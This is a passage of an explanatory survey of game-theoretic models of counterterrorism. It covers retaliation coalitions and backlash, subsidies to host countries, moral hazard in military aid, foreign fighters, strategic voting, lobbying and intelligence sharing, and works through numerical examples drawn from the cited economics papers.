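Here β is the benefit that each member gets from a unit of retaliation by any member, and θ is the damage from a unit of attack. An outsider gets ½γβR in place of the first two terms. The number γ lies between 0 and 2, and when it equals 2, an outsider benefits from each unit of retaliation as much as a member does.

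The organisation's payoff is

Σbᵢtᵢ − ½Σ(dᵢ + tᵢ)² − αuΣtᵢ,

where u is the total proactive effort of all countries and α measures how much that effort raises the cost of attacks. The organisation gains b from each unit of attack on an outsider and b + ωR from each unit on a member. The second term in that sum is the backlash. Retaliation brings the organisation extra resources, but only through attacks on the countries that retaliate.

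Solving the game starts with retaliation. By then the attacks have happened, and one more unit of retaliation brings β to each of the s members. The coalition therefore sets each member's retaliation at

r = sβ,

which makes the total s²β. Each member gets a benefit of s²β² and pays half of that in costs, so it nets ½s²β². An outsider gets ½γs²β². At γ = 1, outsiders therefore gain exactly as much from retaliation as members do after costs.

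One stage earlier, the organisation adds attacks on a country until the gain from the last unit equals its cost. This gives

t = b + s²ωβ − d − αu for a member, and
t = b − d − αu for an outsider.

One more unit of defence prevents one unit of attack on the country that provides it and does not affect attacks on other countries. Every country, whether or not it is in the coalition, therefore chooses d = θ. Defence does not deflect attacks, as in Das and Roy Chowdhury's main analysis. With the same defences, a member suffers s²ωβ more attacks than an outsider, purely because it belongs to the coalition.

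A unit of proactive effort reduces attacks on every country by α. An outsider counts only its own saving and chooses p = αθ, while a coalition of s countries counts the savings of all its members, so each member provides p = sαθ. With I countries in total, proactive effort sums to αθ(I − s + s²).

The next table shows the results of these formulas for ten countries, with α = θ = γ = 1, β = 2, b = 110 and ω = 0.05.

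| | No coalition | Member, coalition of nine | Outsider, coalition of nine | Member, full coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive effort | 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Retaliation | 0 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Attacks suffered | 99 | 35.1 | 27 | 19 |
| Payoff | −100 | 85.9 | 134 | 130.5 |

The full coalition is far better for everyone than no coalition. But a country that left it would get 134 instead of 130.5, so the full coalition is unstable.

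### A member's gain from staying

Subtracting what a country would get after leaving from what it gets as one of s members gives its gain from staying:

G(s) = ½β²[s² − γ(s − 1)²] − θωβs² + ½α²θ²(s − 1)(3 − s).

The first term is the difference between a member's net benefit from retaliation and what it would gain by free-riding on the retaliation of the remaining s − 1 members. The second is the cost of backlash. The third covers the cost of proactive effort and the attacks it prevents. The total number of countries does not appear because the coalition's actions do not affect outsiders' measures. Doubling G gives the expression in Rossi de Oliveira and Silva's condition for a coalition that no member wants to leave.

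The same formula covers outsiders, because an outsider deciding whether to join a coalition of s members compares the same two situations as a member deciding whether to leave a coalition of s + 1. A coalition of s members is therefore stable if G(s) is at least zero and G(s + 1) is at most zero.

Without retaliation, only the last term remains, and it is negative for any coalition of more than three countries. The next table shows why when α and θ both equal 1.

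| Members before one leaves | Extra damage to the country that leaves | Effort costs it saves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 49.5 |

A country that leaves a coalition of ten cuts its proactive effort from 10 to 1. The other nine each cut theirs from 10 to 9, because they no longer count the benefit to the country that left. Total effort therefore falls by 18, and damage to that country rises by 18. When a country leaves a coalition of s countries, its extra damage is 2(s − 1) and its saving on its own effort is ½(s² − 1). The damage grows linearly with the size of the coalition, while the saving grows with the square of its size.

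### How firm the limit of three is

Economists who study environmental agreements know this limit well. Finus and McGinty prove it for identical countries contributing to any public good, as long as each unit brings a constant benefit and each country's cost rises with the square of its contribution. In a coalition of three, a member does equally well by staying or leaving, and they assume that an indifferent country joins. Without that assumption, a pair would be stable as well, because a third country would have no reason to join it.

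Differences between countries can lower or raise the limit on the size of a stable coalition. If countries differ only in their costs, or only in how much they benefit, and make no payments to each other, a coalition of three is stable only if its members are alike. But the full coalition can be stable, even without payments, if the countries that benefit most also have the lowest costs.

The differences between countries may have to be extreme. Finus and McGinty's formula implies that a coalition of four would hold if one country, perhaps the organisation's main target, benefited 20 times as much from proactive measures as each of the others and its costs were 1/250 of theirs. Each of the other three would then contribute 1/250 as much as that country, and total effort would be only about 15 per cent higher than if the four acted separately. Payments between members make large coalitions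 possible for many other combinations of costs and benefits, and Finus and McGinty found that the gains are sometimes very large.

The limit also depends on the choices open to each country. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a many-country version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and found that the maximum number of countries able to sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to well over 200, depending on the problem.

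Sandler's proactive game has a stable coalition of nine if a strike still costs 6 but brings each country only 0.7. Each strike then brings nine members 6.3 in total, which makes striking worthwhile for the coalition, while eight members would get only 5.6. If one of the nine left, the strikes would stop, so all nine stay. Each nets just 0.3, whereas each country would net 13.6 if there were 28 countries and all of them struck.

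In 1994 Barrett called this problem the paradox of cooperation. Many countries take part in a stable agreement only when full cooperation would bring little gain. Later work relied mainly on simulations until *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gave a full mathematical treatment.

### What retaliation adds

In the retaliation game, a coalition can be both large and valuable. For the ten countries in the earlier table, a member's gain from staying in the full coalition has four parts.

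| | No backlash (ω = 0) | Some backlash (ω = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of retaliation that a member would lose by leaving | 38 | 38 |
| Damage avoided through proactive effort | 18 | 18 |
| Extra cost of proactive effort | −49.5 | −49.5 |
| Damage from backlash | 0 | −10 |
| Gain from staying | 6.5 | −3.5 |

Each member nets 200 from retaliation. A country that left would still get 162 from the other nine, so it would lose 38 by leaving. Without backlash, that loss is enough to keep all ten together.

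When ω is 0.05, one country leaves the full coalition, and the other nine stay because each gains 1.9 by doing so. Stronger backlash shrinks the coalition further.

| Strength of backlash (ω) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the stable coalition | 10 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | none |

With these numbers, there is a limit to how large a stable coalition can be, even without backlash. If there were twenty countries instead of ten, only eleven would stay together. This agrees with Rossi de Oliveira and Silva's finding that, when γ is 1 or more, the full coalition can be stable only if there aren't too many countries.

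There is no such limit if

β[β(1 − γ) − 2θω] ≥ α²θ².

The condition requires γ to be below 1, so that outsiders gain less from retaliation than members do after costs. It also requires β to be large compared with the damage from attacks, the backlash and the effectiveness of proactive measures. More effective proactive measures make the coalition harder to hold together, because outsiders get more protection without contributing.

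Rossi de Oliveira and Silva illustrate the possible results with α and θ at 1 and ω at 0.5.

| Outsiders' share of the benefit (γ) | Value of retaliation (β) | Stable coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | All countries, however many |
| 0.5 | 1 | Two |
| 1.5 | 10 | Four |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | None |

Retaliation is worth more than three times as much in the third row as in the first, yet only four countries cooperate. When β is very large, the first term of G outweighs the others, and a country stays only if s² is at least γ(s − 1)². This limits a coalition to five countries when γ is 1.5 and to three when γ is 2, the same limit as without retaliation. Retaliation therefore holds a large coalition together only if members get something from it that outsiders do not.

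### Who benefits from striking back

Whether γ is low depends on where the benefit of retaliation comes from. Rossi de Oliveira and Silva suggest several sources. A tough joint response may deter future attacks. Citizens may feel safer, avenged, better represented or proud of their country's standing. Coalition members may also give one another exclusive trade deals, as in Cárceles-Poveda and Tauman's game.

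Deterrence would also protect countries outside the coalition. According to Rossi de Oliveira and Silva, D. R. Lee and Sandler argued in 1989 that the worldwide benefits of retaliation are a public good. If those were the only benefits, γ would be 2 and at most three countries would cooperate. A large coalition therefore has to rest mainly on revenge, prestige or trade. Trade deals are a weak reason to retaliate, because countries could sign them without attacking anyone, and nothing obvious makes them more valuable with each additional strike.

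If the benefit is mostly revenge and prestige, the payoffs oddly imply that coalition members can be better off with terrorism than without it, because they get the benefit only by retaliating after an attack. In the ten-country example with backlash, each member of the full coalition gets 130.5, but if the organisation did not exist, no country would need any measures and each would get 0. Members are better off with terrorism for any value of b up to 240. It would be more sensible to read β as standing partly for future attacks prevented, but the game has no future attacks. On that reading, outsiders should also share in the benefit, which brings back the limit of three.

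Rossi de Oliveira and Silva also assume, for simplicity, that outsiders never retaliate. But their own examples include countries that retaliated without a coalition, such as Israel, which demolished houses in response to Palestinian attacks. The model's payoffs also give outsiders a reason to retaliate, because an outsider gains ½γβ from its first unit of retaliation and loses almost nothing by it.

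This assumption matters little for a large coalition. If a country that left the full coalition of ten could retaliate alone, without backlash, it would choose 1 unit and gain 0.5, lowering the advantage of staying from 6.5 to 6. If it also valued its own strikes as highly as a member values the coalition's, the advantage would still be 4.5. One country's strikes add very little to the 162 units that the other nine carry out.

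The organisation attacks members more than outsiders only because of backlash. It foresees exactly how much the coalition will retaliate, and this makes attacking members more attractive. Rossi de Oliveira and Silva acknowledge that they leave out any deterrent effect of retaliation on attacks against members. They argue that this strengthens their result, since a coalition that survives backlash would also survive without it. They are right about stability. If retaliation deterred attacks at the same rate as it encourages them in the example (ω = −0.05), a member would gain 16.5 by staying in the full coalition.

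In the game, proactive effort, such as raids carried out before an attack, causes no backlash. Adding backlash need not change which coalitions are stable, even though a member of the full coalition makes ten times as much proactive effort as an outsider. If each unit of a country's effort provoked a fixed amount of extra attack on that country, every government, inside the coalition or outside, would allow for this and cut its effort by the same amount. The member's extra damage from backlash would then exactly offset its savings on effort.

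Retaliation is different because the coalition chooses it after the attacks. By then, holding back can no longer prevent the backlash, so the members ignore the backlash and retaliate at the full rate of sβ. If 2θω is greater than β, they would be better off never retaliating. But a promise not to retaliate would not be credible, for the same reason that the organisation's bluff in the first section was not.

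If the coalition could commit to a level of retaliation in advance, perhaps through a law or treaty that the organisation could see, it would take backlash into account and set each member's retaliation at s(β − θω). In the ten-country example with ω at 0.05, each member would retaliate with 19.5 units instead of 20. This calculation is not in Rossi de Oliveira and Silva's paper, but it uses their payoffs.

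The small cut is enough to make the full coalition stable. A member's gain from staying rises from −3.5 to about 0.7, mostly because the benefit to a country that leaves falls from 162 to 158, as the remaining nine would also retaliate less. Members' own payoffs rise by only about 0.1 each. With ω at 0.1, a binding limit would keep nine countries together instead of seven.

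## When one country hosts the terrorist organisation

The models so far treat countries as targets and do not specify where the organisation is based. It often operates from one country, usually one with a weak government, and attacks both that country and a richer one abroad, as al-Qaeda did from Afghanistan. The host can usually reach the organisation more easily than the richer country can, but may have less reason to try. The richer country can send its own forces, pay the host to act, or both.

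### Paying the host and cutting back at home

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2020), in *Counterterrorism Policy*, modelled this choice as a two-stage game between a rich partner, A, and a host, B. In the first stage, A's central authority, such as its legislature, sets a subsidy, s, for each unit of the host's proactive effort and a tax, t, on each unit of A's own. In the second stage, the countries' security services choose their efforts, g_A and g_B, at the same time. The organisation makes no decision, and a fixed share, θ, of its attacks is directed at the host and the rest at A. Total terrorism, T, falls as the countries' combined effort rises.

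The host's payoff is

ω − (1 − s)g_B + u(θT) + f(αg_B),

where ω is its income and u is the harm from attacks, counted as a negative number. The last term is the value of a more stable regime, and α measures how much stability a unit of effort produces. A campaign by the Afghan government against the Taliban, for example, could reduce attacks in both countries and also strengthen the government's hold on power. A's payoff has no such term.

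A's services add effort until the last unit prevents damage to A worth 1 + t. The host adds effort until the damage its last unit prevents at home, plus the stability that unit gains, is worth 1 − s. As long as both countries act, A's rule alone determines total terrorism, because A cuts its effort by one unit for every unit the host adds. A host that cares more about its stability therefore takes over some of A's work without making anyone safer. The host's extra effort reduces terrorism only if A is doing nothing.

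The host also reduces its effort when A increases its own, but by a smaller amount. If A withdraws a unit of effort, the host has more attacks to prevent and so does more, but it replaces only part of that unit because each unit of its own effort adds less stability than the last.

An invented example shows how A can use this response. Let T be 80 minus total effort, and suppose a third of attacks occur in the host country. A's loss from terrorism is T²/40 and the host's is T²/160, but the host also gains stability worth 1.25g_B − g_B²/80 from its own effort, g_B. The columns show A's best subsidy without a tax, its best tax without a subsidy, and its best combination of the two.

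| | No policy | Subsidy of 25% | Tax of 50% | Subsidy of 20%, tax of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's effort | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Host's effort | 20 | 30 | 25 | 32 |
| Total terrorism | 20 | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| A's cost, including the subsidy | 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 46 |
| Host's cost, less the value of stability | 2.5 | −1.25 | 7.2 | 3.3 |

The tax costs A nothing overall, because the money stays in its treasury. It is meant to make a cut in A's effort believable, and a legal limit on troop numbers could do the same. In this example, the host replaces a third of whatever A withdraws. A accepts more terrorism in return for spending less, so its best policy can raise terrorism in both countries, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler found.

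A sets the subsidy by comparing what it saves with what it pays. Each extra unit from the host lets A drop one of its own, but a higher rate also applies to all the effort the host would have made anyway. In the model, the best rate is

s = 1 − g_B/g_B′,

where g_B′ is the increase in the host's effort per unit of s. Here g_B′ is 40, so the rate is 1 − 32/40, or 20 per cent. If the host responds too weakly, the best subsidy is zero.

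The host gains from the subsidy alone but loses when A combines it with the tax. With the tax in place, refusing the subsidy would raise the host's cost from 3.3 to 6.1. The two countries' total cost is 49.3 with both policies, 46.25 with the subsidy alone and 40.75 at the joint optimum, where the host would supply 50 units and A only 14. Both would be better off if the host paid A between 1.5 and 4.55 to give up the tax and keep the 25 per cent subsidy, but a poor country is unlikely to pay a rich one to keep fighting.

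Suppose instead that the host gains less stability, so that its first unit of effort is worth 0.5 to it rather than 1.25. Without a subsidy, the host free-rides and A supplies all 60 units. A subsidy of up to 25 per cent changes nothing. A's best policy is a 60 per cent subsidy and a 20 per cent tax, under which the host supplies 16 units and A supplies 40. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler see this result in American policy after 2001 in countries such as Kenya, Pakistan and the Philippines, where the United States funded or trained local forces while trying to limit its own involvement.

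A may not become safer when the host receives a larger share of attacks. If the host's share in the original example rose from a third to 40 per cent, A would cut its effort so much that total terrorism would rise from 20 to 24.7. Attacks on A would rise from 13.3 to 14.8, even though its share of the total would fall. A becomes safer only if the returns to proactive measures diminish strongly enough, because A then cuts its effort less.

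Two hosts can also affect each other. In an extension where each host has a separate organisation, if one group shifts towards local targets, A can end up doing less against the other group, whose host then faces more terrorism. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2025), in *A Strategic Analysis of Narcoterrorism*, found that when both hosts export drugs and their resident groups extort money from the trade, counterterrorism can shift terrorism from one host to the other by changing the price of drugs.

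### When the partner's forces do a different job

The 2020 model assumes that a raid by A has the same effect as a raid by the host. In *Military aid, direct intervention and counterterrorism*, Garcia-Alonso, Levine and Smith (2016) allowed the effects to differ, as when one country supplies aircraft and the other ground troops. The rich country moves first, choosing its defence at home, its direct intervention and its subsidy. The host then chooses its effort, and the organisation divides its attacks. Defence in the rich country deflects attacks to the host. Direct intervention may destabilise the host's government, which makes attacks in both countries more likely to succeed.

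Intervention leads the host to do less if the two countries' forces are close substitutes, but may lead it to do more if the forces are complements. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues could not solve the whole game algebraically, so they chose values for the parameters and searched for the best policy by computer.

| | Perfect substitutes | Weaker substitutes | Weaker still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution parameter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
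| Subsidy rate | 24% | 0.5% | 0 |
| Direct intervention | 0 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Host's effort | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

They concluded that the rich country should intervene only if its forces are poor substitutes for the host's. The numerical results give this limited support. The search moved in steps of 0.005, and the largest intervention is only five steps from zero. Lowering the parameter also makes the combined forces much more powerful, so the results mix the effect of poorer substitution with that of a stronger alliance. Before allowing for each country's effectiveness, two efforts of 1 together count as 2 in the first column, 4 in the second and 16 in the third.

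### Aid that ends when the threat ends

Both models have a single round, in which the partner pays for effort it can observe. A real host has to consider what happens to its aid if it defeats the organisation. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, showed that military aid creates moral hazard, meaning it gives the host a reason to act against the donor's purpose. A host that receives aid only while the organisation survives has little incentive to destroy it.

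Suppose a host receives 10 a year in aid from a partner, spends 3 containing the organisation and suffers damage of 5. Destroying the organisation would save the host 8 a year but cost it 10 in aid, so it does just enough to contain the threat. If the host believed that the partner would pay it 4 a year after victory, it would destroy the organisation, because it would then lose only 6 in aid. But the partner has no reason to pay once the organisation has gone, and a host that foresees this will not believe the promise.

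The partner may keep paying even when it understands all this. In Bapat's model, aid also discourages the host from negotiating with the organisation, which helps keep the organisation out of power. The partner gains if that was its main concern, but the arrangement has failed if it wanted the organisation destroyed.

The regime's interest in stability does not necessarily solve the moral hazard problem. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, stability comes from the host's effort itself, whether or not the organisation is shrinking. A government that earns support by fighting therefore has another reason to let the organisation survive. If stability came from defeating the organisation, the regime's interest in stability would counteract the moral hazard.

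Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, found that the problem extends to major donors other than the United States. Aid from other countries weakened the problem but did not remove it, perhaps because those donors care less about whether a particular group survives. Azam and Thelen (2013), in *The Geo-Politics of Foreign Aid and Transnational Terrorism*, found that foreign aid reduces attacks coming from the recipient countries but not attacks inside them. This is what one would expect if hosts protected the donors who paid them but left the organisation in place.

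Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) contrasts two host countries that received American aid. Indonesia's democratic government had almost eliminated the threat of transnational terrorism from its territory, while al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula controlled nearly the whole southern half of Yemen. The prospect of losing aid after victory could have deterred both governments, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. A government's ability to win, and what it stands to gain at home by winning, must matter too.

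### Acting directly or through the host

Nakao (2016), in *Transnational Policing*, asked when a state should pursue attackers abroad itself and when it should pay the country hosting them to do so. In his model, the attackers are many separate people who each benefit differently from attacking. The state pursuing them can catch some before they attack and deter others by threatening punishment.

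If the partner stations its own forces near the attackers, its total cost is

C + X · (1 − F) · (1 − I) · d.

C is the cost of the forces, X the number of potential attackers, F the fraction deterred, I the chance of stopping each undeterred attacker in time, and d the damage from an attack. F rises with the severity of the punishment and the chance of identifying the culprit. If the host does the work, the same formula applies with the host's figures in place of the partner's, and the partner reimburses the host for C.

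Suppose there are 100 potential attackers and each successful attack costs the partner 1. If the partner spends 20 on its own forces, they deter 20 people and stop a fifth of the other 80, which leaves 64 attacks and a total cost of 84. If the partner instead pays the host 30 to act, the host deters 40 people and stops half of the other 60, which leaves 30 attacks and a total cost of 60. In this example, paying the host is cheaper for the partner at any price below 54.

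Nakao gives several reasons why a host may do better. It speaks the attackers' language, has informants, can pass laws and run courts, and can make arrests without violating another country's sovereignty. Its threats may also be easier to believe. A distant state that has already been attacked gains nothing immediate from an expensive retaliation, so it retaliates only if it cares enough about discouraging later attacks. Stationing troops nearby in advance reduces this problem.

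In the late fourteenth century, Ming China failed to suppress Japanese pirates on its own, so it offered Japan's shogunate a profitable trading status in return for action against them. The shogunate refused during a civil conflict and acted only after it had reunified the country. Piracy then fell substantially. If the host is unwilling or unable to act, its partner has to act alone or tolerate the attacks. Nakao places American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia in this category.

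In the basic model, the partner keeps the whole gain because it pays the host exactly what the work costs. The host can do better by hiding that cost. Suppose the partner knows only that the cost is either 30 or 45. Nakao argues that the partner must pay 45 to be sure of the host's help, and so often pays too much. But the partner could instead risk offering 30. In the example, paying 45 gives the partner a total cost of 75, while offering 30 gives 60 if the host accepts and 84 if it refuses. The lower offer is better on average if the chance of a low-cost host is above 37.5 per cent. Cooperation then fails if the host's cost is 45, even though both sides could have gained from a price between 45 and 54.

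If the partner can see the number of attacks but not the host's effort, a host that does its job may still go unpaid because of bad luck. A cautious host will demand extra money for taking that risk.

The partner and the host can also work together if their abilities complement each other. In Nakao's example, the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq, the United States concentrated on surveillance and air strikes while Iraq sent ground troops. If each country hosts people who threaten the other, they can exchange services without payment. Each polices its own territory for the other's benefit and stops if the other does. Suppose this policing costs a country 30 a year, but the exchange leaves it 10 a year better off than sending its own forces abroad. It will keep policing only if it values next year's payoff at 75 per cent or more of this year's. A government that expects to fall soon may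 value it less than that, and some countries may free-ride if the arrangement has many members or monitoring is poor.

### Recruits who come from a third country

A host may also face fighters from abroad, whose home governments have some influence over whether they leave. *A theoretical treatment of foreign fighters and terrorism* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2025) models a host that opposes the organisation on its territory. The organisation sets a wage while the host chooses how tightly to control its border. Potential recruits see both before deciding whether to travel.

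Let p be the chance of getting past the border and h the expected wage at home. A recruit who is caught loses the time he could have spent working. If every fighter makes the same effort, and his commitment to the cause is worth c to him, he travels when

p(c + w) ≥ h, or c ≥ h/p − w.

Higher pay attracts less committed people, while better jobs at home and a tighter border discourage them. The two sides' measures are strategic complements, meaning the organisation pays more when the border is tighter, and the host checks more when the pay is higher.

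In an invented example, 80 potential recruits have commitments spread evenly between 0 and 8, and h is 6.4. Each fighter who arrives adds 10 to the organisation's payoff and subtracts 10 from the host's. Border control costs the host 3,250(1 − p)².

| | Starting values | Better jobs (h = 7.2) | More radical recruits (commitment up to 10) | Host commits first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
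| Chance of getting through | 80% | 79% | 83% | 86% |
| Fighters who arrive | 40 | 35 | 41 | 46 |
| Host's loss, including border costs | 530 | 494 | 502 | 518 |
| Organisation's gain | 200 | 157 | 250 | 241 |

Better jobs reduce the number of fighters, as they always do in the 2025 model, but the organisation partly offsets this by raising wages. Greater radicalisation lowers both wages and border control. In the example, it barely changes the number of fighters, and the host's loss falls because the host saves more on border control than it loses from the extra attacks.

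The host and the organisation both gain if the host can commit to its border policy before the organisation sets wages. The host relaxes its controls because it knows the organisation will then offer lower wages. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe this as de-escalation. In the example, however, more fighters arrive, and the host gains only because its border costs fall from 130 to 62. Other countries that those fighters might later attack would have reason to object.

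The source country's government is not a player, so the model does not derive an agreement between it and the host, but it does show what they could bargain over. The better jobs in the table reduce the host's loss by 36, so the host could pay up to that amount towards a jobs programme. A source government that considered only its own budget would ignore this benefit. Exit checks in the source country would also help, but in the example the host would respond by checking less at its own border, since fewer recruits would reach it. The source would then carry much of the cost of protecting the host, and might not run the checks without payment. The model leaves out the danger from fighters who return home, which could give the source its own reason to act.

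An agreement on jobs could also fail because higher pay can make fighters work harder. In *A Theoretical Treatment of Foreign Fighters and Terrorism*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2024) let recruits choose how hard to fight after they arrive. The organisation again responds to better jobs by raising wages, and each fighter then puts in more effort. The number of fighters may rise or fall, and so may terrorism in the host country. If the extra effort outweighs any fall in numbers, the host's spending on jobs would increase the attacks on it.

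## Voters, shared intelligence and political union

Every model so far treats a country as a single decision maker. In a democracy, voters choose the government, and they may choose it partly for its effect on other governments. Siqueira and Sandler (2007), in *Terrorist backlash, terrorism mitigation, and policy delegation*, studied two countries where voters do this. Voters in each country elect a leader who will do less against the organisation than they would themselves, and both countries end up worse off.

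### Why voters choose reluctant leaders

The game has three stages. Voters in the two countries elect their officials at the same time, and the officials then separately choose proactive effort, θ₁ and θ₂. Finally, the organisation decides whether to launch a campaign against both countries, and a second group, which sympathises with it, attacks one of them in reprisal. Siqueira and Sandler give the London bombers of July 2005, who shared al-Qaeda's beliefs, as one example of such a group. Officials want the same things as voters, except that they may weigh reprisals differently.

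The organisation gets h from a successful campaign, m from a failed one and b from doing something else. If g is the chance of failure, it launches the campaign when

gm + (1 − g)h + γ ≥ b,

where γ is its inclination to violence, which neither voters nor officials can observe. They know only that the probability of a campaign falls as the countries' combined effort rises, and that each extra unit lowers it by less than the one before.

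The second group usually attacks the country that acts more harshly, although it may also hold an older grudge against one of them. The probability that it attacks Country 1 is

π₁ = ½ + (θ₁ − θ₂)/2ψ,

where a larger ψ means that grudges matter more and current policy matters less. It always attacks one of the two, so anything that makes Country 1 safer from reprisals puts Country 2 in greater danger.

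In an invented example, a campaign causes damage of 100 to each country and occurs with probability (1 − Θ/20)², where Θ is combined effort. A reprisal causes damage of 20, and each extra unit of effort raises a country's risk of suffering it by 10 percentage points. Effort of θ costs a country θ²/2.

If both officials weigh reprisals exactly as their voters do, each supplies 4 units. The last unit prevents expected damage of 6 from the campaign, which equals its cost of 4 plus the 2 it adds in expected reprisals.

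Each official takes the other's effort as given, but voters choose before either official acts, so their choice can influence the other country's effort. If Country 1's voters elect someone who will make one unit less proactive effort, Country 2's official will make a third of a unit more, because proactive measures are strategic substitutes. This increase reduces campaign damage to Country 1 by about 2 and shifts expected reprisals worth about 0.7 from Country 1 to Country 2. Country 1's voters therefore gain by electing someone who worries about reprisals more than they do. In the example, each electorate's best choice, if the other chooses the same, is an official who gives reprisals 2.6 times as much weight as the voters do.

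| Officials elected | Effort, Country 1 | Effort, Country 2 | Chance of a campaign | Loss, Country 1 | Loss, Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both share their voters' views | 4.0 | 4.0 | 36% | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| More cautious in Country 1 only | 1.6 | 4.8 | 46% | 51.1 | 74.2 |
| More cautious in both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 58% | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Joint optimum, for comparison | 6.7 | 6.7 | 11% | 43.3 | 43.3 |

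This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between electorates. Whichever official Country 2 elects, Country 1's voters do better with the cautious one (51.1 against 54, or 70.6 against 74.2). When both electorates choose the cautious official, neither avoids any reprisals, because the two countries again look equally harsh and each still has an even chance of being hit. The only effect is to make a campaign more likely. The result would be less bleak if reprisals became rarer when both governments were milder, but the model rules this out.

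Siqueira and Sandler also describe a case in which voters elect an official who worries less about reprisals than they do. In their model, when both groups attack a country, the official's weight applies to the damage from both. An official with a higher weight therefore has a stronger reason to prevent the organisation's campaign too, and may make more effort. This happens when extra effort reduces the chance of a campaign by a larger percentage than it raises the chance of a reprisal, and a reprisal alone would do little damage. Voters who want less effort then choose the official with the lower weight. This case cannot arise in the invented example, which applies the weight only to the reprisal.

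The voters' plan works only if Country 2's official knows whom Country 1 has elected and expects that person to stay reluctant. It also requires a second target because, as Siqueira and Sandler point out, if the organisation threatened only one country, that country's voters would have nobody to pass the work or the reprisals to.

Their main illustration is the Spanish election that followed the Madrid bombings of 2004. Spanish voters blamed the government's stance against al-Qaeda for the attack. But the government had also wrongly accused the Basque group ETA, which gave voters another reason to remove the government. The election is therefore weak evidence that voters were thinking about other countries' efforts.

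### When politics pushes the other way

The same kind of voting can help when the policy is defence. Sandler and Siqueira report in their survey that voters may elect an official who cares less than they do about damage from attacks and will therefore post fewer guards. Because defence is usually a strategic complement, the neighbour then also posts fewer guards and deflects fewer attacks.

A two-country version of the defensive example in the section on stable coalitions shows the size of the gain. Let attacks on a country be 10 − x + 0.5y, where x is its own defence and y is its neighbour's. Its loss is half the square of attacks plus half the square of its defence. If officials share their voters' views, each country chooses 6.7 units of defence and loses 44.4. If voters choose strategically, they elect officials who count damage at 88 per cent of its value. Each country's defence then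 falls to 6.1 units and its loss to 42.8. At the joint optimum, each country would choose 4 units and lose 40.

Elections can also encourage too much defence. In a 2007 model by Bueno de Mesquita, which Sandler and Siqueira describe, voters observe defensive measures against particular tactics but not the proactive work that prevents attacks of every kind. Voters reward what they observe, so the government overspends on it. In Di Lonardo's model, left-wing incumbents respond to threats more aggressively than right-wing ones because they need to convince voters that they can be trusted to fight terrorism.

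Companies may have more influence than voters. *Politically influenced counterterrorism policy and welfare efficiency* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2022) adds firms that sell equipment for proactive measures, such as drones, and lobby governments to use more of it. If the firms lobby only one government, total proactive effort rises and terrorism falls. The lobbied country is worse off because it pays for more effort than is in its interest, while the other country free-rides. Countries already tend to take too many defensive measures, and lobbying for these generally makes the excess worse.

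If the firms lobby both governments, their pressure can happen to cancel out free riding, and cooperation between the governments may then do harm. In the earlier campaign example without reprisals, each country acting separately and without lobbying supplies 5 units of effort and loses 37.5. At the joint optimum, each would supply 6.7 and lose 33.3. If lobbying makes each government value a unit of effort at 3.3 more than its real benefit, both supply 6.7 even when they act separately. If they then set their effort jointly, each supplies 7.8 and loses 35.2, because cooperation ends the free riding but not the lobbying.

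Economists call this a second-best problem. When one source of inefficiency has to stay, removing another may make the outcome worse. The same idea explains a surprising result about the European Union, in which sharing intelligence, a limited form of cooperation, does better than a more ambitious one.

### Intelligence that each country keeps to itself

Jensen (2012), in *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism*, compared two countries that share intelligence with two that don't. Each government either pays C for defence or does nothing. The organisation then attacks once. If only one country has defended itself, the organisation attacks the other; otherwise it is equally likely to attack either. A successful attack does damage D, and defence lowers the chance of success from 1 to p.

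When both governments know D, a country that defends itself alone saves D/2, so neither gains by defending alone if D is no more than 2C. For the two countries together, defence is worthwhile only if D is above 2C/(1 − p). When D is between 2C and 2C/(1 − p), both defend, although both would be better off if neither did, as in Sandler's defensive game.

A government that knows only what its own agency has found has another reason to defend itself, because its neighbour may have seen something alarming and put up defences, leaving the undefended country as the only easy target. Jensen found that governments therefore defend themselves at lower levels of expected damage than they would if they pooled their intelligence.

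In Jensen's example, each agency monitors a different part of the organisation's activities, and D is the sum of what the two agencies find. With p equal to one half and a scale on which each finding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, Jensen's formulas give the following results for two costs of defence.

| | Pooled, C = 50 | Separate, C = 50 | Pooled, C = 80 | Separate, C = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
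| Chance that both defend | 50% | 67% | 8% | 0 |
| Chance that only one defends | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss of the two countries together | 117 | 142 | 106 | 100 |

With these numbers, the best policy for the two countries together is never to defend, which gives an expected loss of 100. When defence costs 50, a government acting on its own intelligence defends if its agency's finding is above 18, even though a finding of 18 implies expected damage of only 68. If the two countries pool their intelligence, they defend only when D is above 100.

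When defence costs 80, pooling intelligence does harm. One agency's most alarming possible finding is 100, which implies expected damage of 150. Defending alone would then save 75, less than it costs, so without pooling neither government defends itself. With pooling, two alarming findings can put D above 160, and both governments then defend themselves. Jensen concluded that separate intelligence makes excess defence worse when countries already expect a serious threat, but may reduce it when they expect a minor one.

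The kind of intelligence also matters. The agencies in Jensen's model learn how much damage the organisation can do, whereas Sandler's warning about shared intelligence concerned its preferred targets.

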